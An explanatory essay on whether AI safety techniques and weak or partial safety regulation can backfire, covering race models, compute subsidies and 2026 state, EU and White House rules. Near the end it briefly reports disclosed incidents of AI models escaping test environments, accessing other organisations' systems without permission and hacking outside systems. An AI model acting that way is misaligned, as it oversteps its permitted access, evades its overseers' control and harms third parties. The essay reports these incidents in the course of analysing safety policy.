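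Lipsey argues persuasively that distortions are common, and the labour market supports his argument. A policy aimed at one industry can do most of its damage in the labour market, through changes in hours too small for most people to notice. Even a policy that affects only a few activities can therefore do serious harm if one of them is as large as the labour market.

But widespread distortions don't necessarily make reversals common, as the two-distortion test showed, and Lipsey's list does not show how often reversals happen. The carbon studies give some support to Harberger's method, since the researchers got useful answers by focusing on one or two distorted markets and ignoring most of the others. Those answers could still change if the researchers left out an important distorted market.

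Harberger and Lipsey are fairly close in practice. Harberger thought that economists would more often have to compare two farm programmes, or decide whether a bridge was worth its cost, than find the best arrangement for a whole economy. Lipsey quotes this approvingly and recommends the same kind of limited, specific work. According to *Second‐Best Theory* (2017), a survey of the field, Harberger's approach became part of cost–benefit analysis and brought second-best reasoning into the evaluation of public programmes.

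Cost–benefit analysts often do this with *shadow prices*, which measure what society gains from having one more unit of something. A shadow price can differ from the market price, as when an hour of work is worth more to society than the worker is paid. Drèze and Stern (1990), in *Policy Reform, Shadow Prices, and Market Prices*, find no general presumption that governments should bring the two closer together. Whether they should depends on the policy tools they have. The carbon studies support this, since the same limit on emissions can help or harm depending on whether the government can collect revenue and use it to cut other taxes.

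None of these economists has systematically counted reversals. A tally of their studies would probably exaggerate how often reforms backfire, because researchers tend to study policies where they already suspect a problem. Fowlie and colleagues, for example, chose cement partly because a few companies dominate the industry, which made Buchanan's warning likely to apply.

The evidence suggests that other distortions change how much a fix achieves, often by a lot. There is much less reason to expect them to make the fix do more harm than good, unless its direct benefit is small and it worsens a large distortion elsewhere. Even then, doing nothing may not be the best response. In several of the carbon cases, a smaller charge, a tax on imports or a better use of the revenue turned a loss into a gain.

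## Does better safety technology make an AI race safer?

Better safety techniques make it less dangerous to build AI at any given speed. But if danger is part of what holds developers back, the same techniques may lead them to go faster, which would cancel some or all of the benefit. Gan estimates how much of the benefit a race would cancel, using a model of three developers competing while AI takes over AI research.

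### How a developer chooses its speed

The race in this model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so progress accelerates. If developers spend 50% of their computing power on making AI more capable, the race lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three months.

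Every month carries some danger of catastrophe, which Gan defines as AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. A powerful system is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training each stronger system adds further danger. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

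A developer that slows down reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there. To compare the two effects, the model sums the monthly dangers to get a total hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The *value of a month*, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. At a research share of 50%, V is about 0.083, or 8.3%. The extra knowledge removes about 11%, and the longer exposure adds back a little under 3%.

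Delay also hurts the developer, because money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less and because the developer loses ground in the contest for market leadership. If all three developers are level, a month's lead raises a developer's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 2.5% of what it expects to have at the end. A month is therefore worth 2.75% to the developer in total.

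A developer that bore all the harm from its own speed would accept another month of delay whenever this cut the hazard by at least 2.75%. But because of the hazard externality, each of the three developers counts only its own third of that harm, so it holds out for a hazard cut three times as large, about 8.3%. In symbols, the race settles where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term, Nr, is the number of developers (N) times the monthly discount rate (r). It equals 0.75%, of which 0.25% comes from impatience and 0.5% from the hazard externality. The second term reflects the contest for the prize. It depends on how strongly an earlier arrival improves a developer's odds (κ), the number of rivals it can take the prize from (N − 1), and the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end (π), which Gan sets at one half. With κ at 0.075 a month, this term is 7.5%.

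If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, they all arrive together and none gains on the others. The industry then takes the whole hazard into account, and its only reason not to delay is impatience, so it slows down until V equals r, or 0.25%.

In these results, racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the developers as a group nearly halts research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. It lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 6%. The best rule that delays arrival by at most a year leaves a risk of 47%.

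### How the contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other

The model also gives the outcome when only one of the two distortions is present.

| | With the contest | Without the contest |
|---|---|---|
| **With the hazard externality** | 50% research, 75% risk | 0.33% research, 12% risk |
| **Without the hazard externality** | 3.1% research, 33% risk | 0.06% research, 6% risk |

Removing the contest lowers the risk by 63 points (91% of the gap between racing and the common rule) if it is done first, but by only 27 points (39%) if it is done after removing the hazard externality.

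The order matters because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. A developer that counts only a third of the harm behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. The contest adds 7.5% to the hazard cut that a developer demands for a month's delay when the externality is present, and 2.5% when it is absent. Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

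The two distortions make each other worse, so by the two-distortion test neither removal can produce a reversal.

### What more safety research achieves

Gan sets the developers' safety effort in this model, rather than letting them choose it, and then calculates what happens if every developer has to spend more.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
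|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With five times as much safety research, developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The model's equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if developers had kept that share at 50%. The faster race therefore cancels roughly a quarter of that reduction.

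Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of it yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise their research share to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit, so the safety research is still well worth having.

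When developers know more about safety, further delay removes less hazard, so they speed up. At the old speed, V would fall below 8.3%, so they accelerate until it returns to that level. Some of this acceleration is reasonable. Even under a common rule, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, the industry raises its research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and its risk still falls.

Better safety research can also slow a race down. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, delay achieves so little that developers race as fast as they can, putting 95% of their computing power into research, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline level makes delay more useful, and developers reduce that share of computing power to 50%. Over this range, the slowdown adds to the benefit of better safety research.

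Better safety technology would make the race more dangerous only if a small gain in safety led to a large increase in speed. If the racers in the baseline went from 50% research to the maximum of 95% with no change in safety, the risk would rise from 75% to 81%. A safety improvement that cuts the risk by more than a few points would therefore still make the race safer, even if the racers responded by speeding up as much as they could.

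All these figures describe an illustrative scenario. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chooses the strength of the contest so that developers settle on 50% research, so the contest's large role partly follows from these assumptions. With a baseline risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if it is done first and 44% on average over the two orders, so the hazard externality matters slightly more than the contest. Below a baseline risk of about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to push developers past 50% research without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though the question was broader than the danger of a full-speed race.

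The safety results all use the 75% baseline, so the size of the offset at lower risks is unknown. The model also cannot show whether developers would cut safety spending under pressure, because it holds that spending fixed.

### Does danger hold developers back?

In Gan's model, safer technology speeds developers up because they take danger into account, at least partly. Other models differ on whether developers take danger into account.

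*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which developers act as if the technology were harmless. A catastrophe would hurt a developer just as much if its rival caused it, so the risk doesn't affect its choice between deploying first and letting the rival go first. If that is right, a safety technique wouldn't speed up the race by making the technology less dangerous, and it would keep its full benefit.

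In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that whether better safety technology makes an AI race safer depends on which aspect of safety improves. In their model, two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Staying at the threshold is safe, but once the more advanced firm goes beyond it, both firms risk disaster. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

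Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and the threshold rises at half their top speed. Pacing then lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the danger of running ahead is constant, pacing is better for both firms when that danger is at least 5% a year. If safety research speeds up, so that the threshold rises at 80% of top speed, pacing lowers growth by only 2 points and is better for both firms when the danger is at least 2% a year. Faster safety research therefore encourages pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that it never rules out a race, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

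Making it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose the threshold is rising at half speed and the firms are pacing themselves because running ahead carries a 6% risk of disaster a year. A new technique then cuts that risk to 4%. Both firms now do better by racing, so pacing cannot last, and the risk of disaster over ten years rises from zero to about 33%. The firms gain, since they chose to race for the profits, but the model leaves out the losses that a disaster would impose on everyone else. If those losses are large enough, the technique has produced a reversal, and the remaining distortion is the harm to others that the firms ignore.

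*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people respond to danger in such a race. The experiment paired participants, who chose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback at the end. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

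Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. Their rivals affected their choices more. Participants took more risks after a rival had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more than those who were ahead, although the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. If developers behave the same way, safer technology would not speed them up much. But the setback in the experiment affected only the person who took the risk, and a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system would probably study the danger more carefully than a participant in a short game.

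### When a safer technology leads to more disasters

The clearest case of a reversal comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model when two rival states deploy a technology before they have learned to use it safely. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level each period. At the third level, it can use the technology without risk. Before that, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

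A disaster is a loss of 1 for each state. Losing the race is a smaller loss, called enmity, and the winner loses nothing. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25% chance of advancing a level per period. The weaker version of the AI has a 5% risk of disaster and fails harmlessly half the time, while the powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time.

Suppose both states are at the second level, and each use of the powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster. That risk is high enough that both can settle on the weaker version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9%. Now suppose researchers cut the risk of the powerful version to 20%. Each state would then do better to switch to it while the other holds back, so both deploy it, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 21%. Each state's expected loss also rises, from 0.22 to 0.33. The researchers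 would have had to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to keep the overall chance of disaster at about 9%.

The rivalry turns the safety gain into a loss. A lone state in this model would wait until it had mastered the technology, so making the early version safer would not help it. If a lone state had enough to lose by waiting that it deployed early, the same improvement would help it.

The reversal also depends on the states having held back before the technology improved. Even at a 22% risk, each state would use the powerful version if it expected the other to do so. Stafford and colleagues focus on the safest outcome that the states could sustain. If the states had already failed to restrain each other, the improvement from 22% to 20% would have lowered the overall chance of disaster from 23% to 21%.

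Greater enmity between rivals never reduces the overall danger. But it makes a safety technique more likely to help, since bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version of the technology. Among milder rivals, a modest safety improvement can lead a cautious state to deploy it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that these weapons were safe enough, even though substantial risks remained.

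The researchers suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. Scientists could also work on making the weaker version safer, which gives states a reason to prefer it. In the example, the restraint at 20% would have survived if the weaker version had also become a little safer.

It is much less clear how often such reversals happen. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, developed by a group that includes all three of these researchers, in which competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. Competition can even raise the total risk, but only if the breakthrough applies at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in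 practice.

The difference probably comes from the choices developers have. A state that can only pick one version or another may jump from a safe choice to a dangerous one after a small change. A developer that can adjust its speed in small steps will usually respond with a small adjustment, as in Gan's model. Deciding whether to release a system is closer to the first case, and deciding how much computing power to use for research is closer to the second.

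In both models with a trade-off between safety and performance, safety techniques help most reliably when developers are already reckless. Modeling Cooperation explains that a company already at the limit of performance cannot turn extra safety into more capability, while one that still holds back for safety's sake can take much more risk.

### Cheaper computing power and safety subsidies

A government might try to help developers afford more safety research by making computing power cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a model where developers choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

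s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ), where p = B·Xₚ^β.

Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts of computing power a developer spends on safety and performance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing power. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance, p, rises.

If identical developers buy more computing power and divide it between safety and performance as before, safety improves only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that cheaper computing power lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, a 10% risk of disaster falls to about 8.5% when θ is 0.5, but rises to about 13.6% when θ is 2.

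For safety, this is a reversal. A developer with no rivals would have no reason in this model to improve performance and could use all the extra computing power for safety, but the contest leads it to use some for each. Whether the real θ is above or below α/β is an empirical question, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk that this AI causes a catastrophe, depending on how many firms are racing.

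The effect of subsidising a single developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A small subsidy may lower safety for the same reason as a general fall in price. A very large one makes that developer so dominant that its rivals can barely compete, and it can then afford to spend heavily on safety. In the model, the chance of a disaster approaches zero as that developer's costs approach zero. But this result assumes that the prize is fixed. If the developer also valued better performance for its own sake, it might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

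Sometimes it is best to subsidise the developer that cares most about safety, as one would expect. Suppose developers differ in how difficult they think safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the gap between their beliefs is large enough, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is difficult than the one that thinks it is easy.

But when developers differ in how much a disaster would harm them, subsidising the less cautious one was better in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried. Helping the more cautious developer puts pressure on its rival, which cuts its safety spending to keep up. Helping the less cautious one removes that pressure, and the more cautious developer, now behind, does not cut its own safety spending as much.

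This result ranks one subsidy against another, so it does not show that helping the cautious developer is worse than doing nothing. It would be worse only if the rival's cuts to safety outweighed the extra safety the subsidy produces. In some cases where θ is high and one developer is better at producing performance, the safest policy is to subsidize no one. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so these findings are patterns across the cases they tried, not general proofs.

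### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue more broadly that safety work may do harm even if it never speeds anyone up. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from eventually falling, so if she gets it, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

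Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that a serious safety failure will eventually happen, and that the result will be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails. Safety measures postpone the first failure, and AI becomes more powerful in the meantime. If people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and invite anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because those do not help the danger grow.

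Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows and so prevent failure. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires far more precision than destruction does. They compare improving safety to aiming at smaller and smaller targets on a dartboard, each disproportionately harder to hit. AI could also help with safety, but even if its powers to protect and to harm were evenly matched, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous, and a later one would be worse.

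Another reply is to make failures less harmful, for example by limiting how much damage a failing system can do. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can be useful, but think it faces the same obstacles. They also warn that such measures may themselves delay failure until AI is more powerful.

A third reply is that we should count all the harm, not only the harm from the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. If they save it, the first successful attack will be a bigger one, but they should obviously save it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but answer that nobody can be certain of later AI disasters in the way that the example makes the later attacks certain. A small early disaster might also lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one.

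That answer is reasonable, but it weakens their case, which started from the premise that failure is certain. It also depends on an assumption left unstated in the climbing story, that an early fall ends the climb. If the climber gets up and starts again, withholding the chalk only adds another fall.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on certainty. Suppose the first failure does end the climb. Failures arrive at a rate h per year, the damage from a failure starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, and the danger ends for good at a rate q, because developers stop or find a lasting solution. As long as h + q is greater than g, the expected damage is

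h/(h + q − g).

If failure is certain, q is zero. With g at 10%, a safety measure that halves h from 50% to 25% then raises the expected damage from 1.25 to 1.67, as the argument claims. If q is 20%, the same measure lowers the expected damage from 0.83 to 0.71. Safety measures do harm only if g is greater than q, meaning that the yearly growth rate of the damage from a failure exceeds the yearly chance of escaping the danger altogether.

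Below that point, the effect reverses because nobody will stop AI from becoming more powerful, which is the remaining distortion. If someone could stop it, better safety technology would be harmless. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or halt in development. A pause raises q and lowers g, so the argument is not a reason to oppose one.

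There may also be a limit to how bad a failure can get. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if there is, their argument applies only until AI can cause a failure that bad. After that, g is zero, and any chance of escape makes safety measures worthwhile. They doubt that human extinction is the limit, since AI might inflict something worse. If extinction is the limit, the argument counts against safety measures only while AI is too weak to cause it.

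## Can a weak or partial AI safety rule be worse than none?

Developers can offset the benefit of a safety technique by going faster. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a legal minimum for safety can also backfire, even though no product may fall below it. If the minimum is low and binds only one of the companies that build a product, the product can end up less safe than it would be with no rule at all.

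### Two companies and one product

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as screening patients. In the simplest version of the model, events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
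3. The developer builds the model and brings its safety up to a level g.
4. The specialist adapts it and brings the final safety up to t, which cannot be lower than g.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case neither earns anything. Otherwise customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so the profits are

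developer: δrt − c₀g²

specialist: (1 − δ)rt − c₁(t − g)².

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 units of safety, the point at which its marginal cost reaches 0.5, its share of the revenue from each extra unit. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

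Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The companies already do slightly better than that, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to make up the whole 0.49 or leave the market. Staying is barely worthwhile, since it earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401. The developer also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which leaves it better off than before, so it does no safety work and final safety falls to 0.49.

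A lower floor can do more damage. If the developer does nothing, it earns half the floor, which is more than its original 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. A floor just above 0.375 therefore lowers safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before, so the rule has no effect.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
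|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist double the original level of safety, and both companies earn more. Without the floors, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of its own work and receives half of the revenue from it. An agreement to do more would fail because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe the pair of floors as a commitment device, and suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

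The table also shows that a floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces the same safety as the two floors together. The developer's floor changes who pays for that safety. Without it, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. A specialist with a more profitable alternative would leave, and there would be no product.

A floor on the developer alone never lowers safety in this example, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. A floor of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38 if it binds the specialist, but raises it to 0.63 if it binds the developer.

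### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues prove that the example generalizes. For any positive values of r, c₀ and c₁, and any split that gives both companies some revenue, there is a floor on the specialist that lowers safety. This is because, with a floor just below the unregulated level, the developer loses almost no revenue if it stops work but saves a substantial amount.

The same reasoning gives the maximum size of the effect. By cutting its contribution from g to zero, the developer saves c₀g², which equals δrg/2 at its chosen g. It loses δr for each unit by which final safety falls, so it will accept a fall of up to g/2. A weak floor can therefore lower safety by at most half of the developer's original contribution, as long as the specialist can still make a profit alone. If the developer gets only 10% of the revenue in the example above, it contributes 0.05 of the original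 safety level of 0.5, and the worst floor lowers safety by 5%.

The theorem shows that some weak floor backfires, but most floors do not. A floor at or above the safety level that companies would reach without it cannot lower safety, because companies have to meet it. In the example, only floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire.

Renegotiation narrows the range of floors that lower safety, because the companies settle their split after they know the rule and can adjust it in response. In the proof that uses the 0.49 floor, they pick the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer's share rises to nearly 88%, the developer does half of the safety work, and the specialist earns nothing. Final safety is still 0.49. But at a floor of 0.38, the companies earn more by cutting the developer's share to 48%. With a smaller share, the developer was contributing slightly less to safety, so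 it would save less by stopping, and it keeps contributing. By the model's formulas, only floors above about 0.44 lower safety when the companies can renegotiate, and by no more than about 12%.

A more serious limitation is that customers in this model can see how safe a product is and pay in proportion, while AI customers often can't. If they notice only a tenth of any improvement, so that r is 0.1, the two companies reach a level of 0.05 without regulation, and only a floor below 0.05 could backfire. Almost any floor worth writing into law would be higher. So when the market rewards safety less, the case for a rule is stronger and a weak rule is less risky.

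The fuller version of the model adds performance, which customers also pay for. Laufer and colleagues used a computer to solve 49,686 cases of this version with different floors and splits. Weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist again lowered safety when set just below the unregulated level. The rules that raised both companies' profits were those that constrained the two about equally. In some other cases, a floor on the specialist alone led the developer to work only on performance and leave safety to the specialist.

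All of this assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and punish any shortfall. If inspectors missed some violations, the developer could not rely on the specialist to make up the difference, and would have more reason to keep contributing. But the specialist might then fail to comply, which is a worse problem.

### Is this a second-best problem?

A measure counts as a reversal only if it would have helped on its own. The 0.49 floor does not qualify, because it would have no effect if the developer kept contributing 0.25, whether from habit or because the law required it. Floors above 0.5 would help directly, but they never reduce safety. With one specialist, then, the backfire is simpler. The law makes one company responsible for the result, and the other company leaves its share of the work to it.

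A floor of 0.49 reduces safety by only 2%, but it cuts the companies' combined profit by a third, from 0.375 to 0.25. This happens because one company does all the work, which is wasteful when costs rise with the square of effort.

With several specialists, a safety floor that applies only to them can lower safety. Laufer and colleagues give an example in which one developer supplies three specialists in different fields. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and lowers the total. If the developer must also meet a floor of 0.8, the specialists' floor raises safety in the least safe field without lowering it in the others. When only the specialists are regulated, a distortion remains because the developer receives only some of the revenue from its own safety work.

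A regulator in that position has better options than repealing the rule. It can regulate the developer as well, or raise the minimum standard above what the market already provides. Both require knowing roughly what the market provides, which is difficult in AI.

The real AI industry differs from the model in two ways. First, large developers sell directly to the public as well as through specialists, so a developer that stopped its safety work would damage its own products too. Second, some of the gravest dangers arise before any specialist is involved. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents as well. Rules that bind only specialists,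 such as hospital software companies, could not have prevented these incidents, whether or not such rules also lead developers to do less safety work.

### When a rule is unnecessary or too strict

A rule can also fail when it binds everybody. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two participants work through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize. Those who take precautions spend a little on them and move at a speed of 1. Those who cut corners move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

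When the race is short, the final prize matters much more than income along the way, and the arithmetic is simple. Count the whole prize, earned at the safe speed, as 1 per race. Two careful racers tie and get half each. Two reckless ones also tie, but they finish sooner and may lose everything, so each gets s(1 − p)/2. The careful outcome is better for both if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

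p > 1 − 1/s.

That does not make the careful outcome likely. A reckless racer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and the careful one gets nothing. In the model, participants tend to copy whoever is doing better. If a racer is equally likely to meet either type, care earns an average of 1/4 and recklessness earns 3s(1 − p)/4. Care spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose cutting corners makes a racer 50% faster, so s is 1.5. The two boundaries are then 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide races into three kinds:

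- If the risk of a setback is above 78%, racers choose to be careful anyway, so a rule changes nothing.
- If it is between 33% and 78%, racers cut corners although all of them would do better if none did. A rule helps.
- If it is below 33%, the racers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, and a rule that forces them to be careful makes them worse off.

At a risk of 60%, for instance, two reckless racers get 0.3 each, when they could have had 0.5 each if both had been careful. But a racer who becomes careful while the others stay reckless gets nothing.

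Han and colleagues conclude that governments should know how risky and how fast a race is before they regulate it. But their lowest range, where speed is worth the danger, may be too wide, because they measure welfare as the average payoff of the racers. If every setback also harms people outside the race as much as it harms the racer, the lower boundary drops from 33% to 17%. If outsiders lose ten times as much as the racer, it drops to 3%. Racers ignore those losses, so the upper boundary stays at 78%, and a rule then helps across nearly the whole range below it. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, the range where speed is worth the danger could be very small.

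When a rule does harm in this model, it is because the racers are right to hurry and the rule stops them, not because of any other distortion. The harm comes from a mistake about how much safety is worth having, which the theory of the second best does not help explain.

The model also includes a mild form of enforcement, in which an inspector may catch a reckless racer in each round, and the racer then loses that round's income. In a short race, the chance of being caught does not appear in either boundary, because a racer who loses a few rounds of income can still win the prize. Weak enforcement is therefore useless in a short race, though not harmful, and penalties have to threaten the prize itself to work. In a long race, income along the way matters more, and a high enough chance of being caught makes recklessness rare.

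### The rules in December 2026

Both models are about rules that require a certain standard of safety. Most rules for leading AI developers instead require mainly that they write down what they do, report accidents and let others check.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to the companies that train the largest models. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, from the news service The Paypers (2026), puts New York's fines at up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in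 any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers both parties in Laufer's model and separates them partly by how much computing power a company uses. Developers of the most powerful general models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also give the companies that build on their models the information those companies need. Other duties apply to companies that supply or use AI in areas the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring.

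The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge signed on September 29, 2026 by six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here just means AI, and is President Trump's preferred name for it. Mascellino describes four layers of checks: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

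| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | How safe a model must be, how fast to develop it, what specialists do |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers earning over $500 million | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | As in California |
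| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in California |
| EU AI Act, taking effect in stages | General developers, and companies that supply or use high-risk systems | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models, separate duties for high-risk uses | The speed of development, and much of the judgement about which risks are acceptable |
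| White House Accord, voluntary | Nobody in law; six companies have pledged to follow it | Four layers of controls and audits | Nearly everything else, including whether to comply |

None of these laws is the kind that backfires in Laufer's model. The harmful kind binds only the specialist, whereas the three state laws bind only the developer. They also give a developer no assurance that someone else will make up for its neglect. The European law binds both parties, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025, which is the safer order, judging by the model.

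The harmful arrangement is more likely to come from ordinary laws on particular products, such as medical devices. These laws set a standard for the seller of the final product, but no US federal law sets one for the developer of the underlying model. The developer of a general-purpose model could reasonably expect its medical customers to fix whatever the law required them to fix. This would reduce safety only if the standard were lower than what the two companies would have achieved without it, and medical standards are usually meant to be higher.

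Enforcement is a more obvious weakness. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of that. If the AI race is short, in the sense of Han's model, a penalty of this size would hardly deter anyone from cutting corners on safety, although publicity and lawsuits might.

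The American rules are partial in another sense, because three of them come from individual states. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress should act instead of the states because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. But in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

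### Has any of these rules made AI less safe?

There appears to be no evidence that any of these measures has backfired. That is weak reassurance, because evidence has had little time to build up. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the accord is two months old. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

The alarming incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, do not show that the law made anything worse. Companies may have reported a larger share of incidents, and their models were also becoming much more capable. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, existing rules did not prevent the failure, but they backfired only if the executives would have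 taken the warnings more seriously without the rules.

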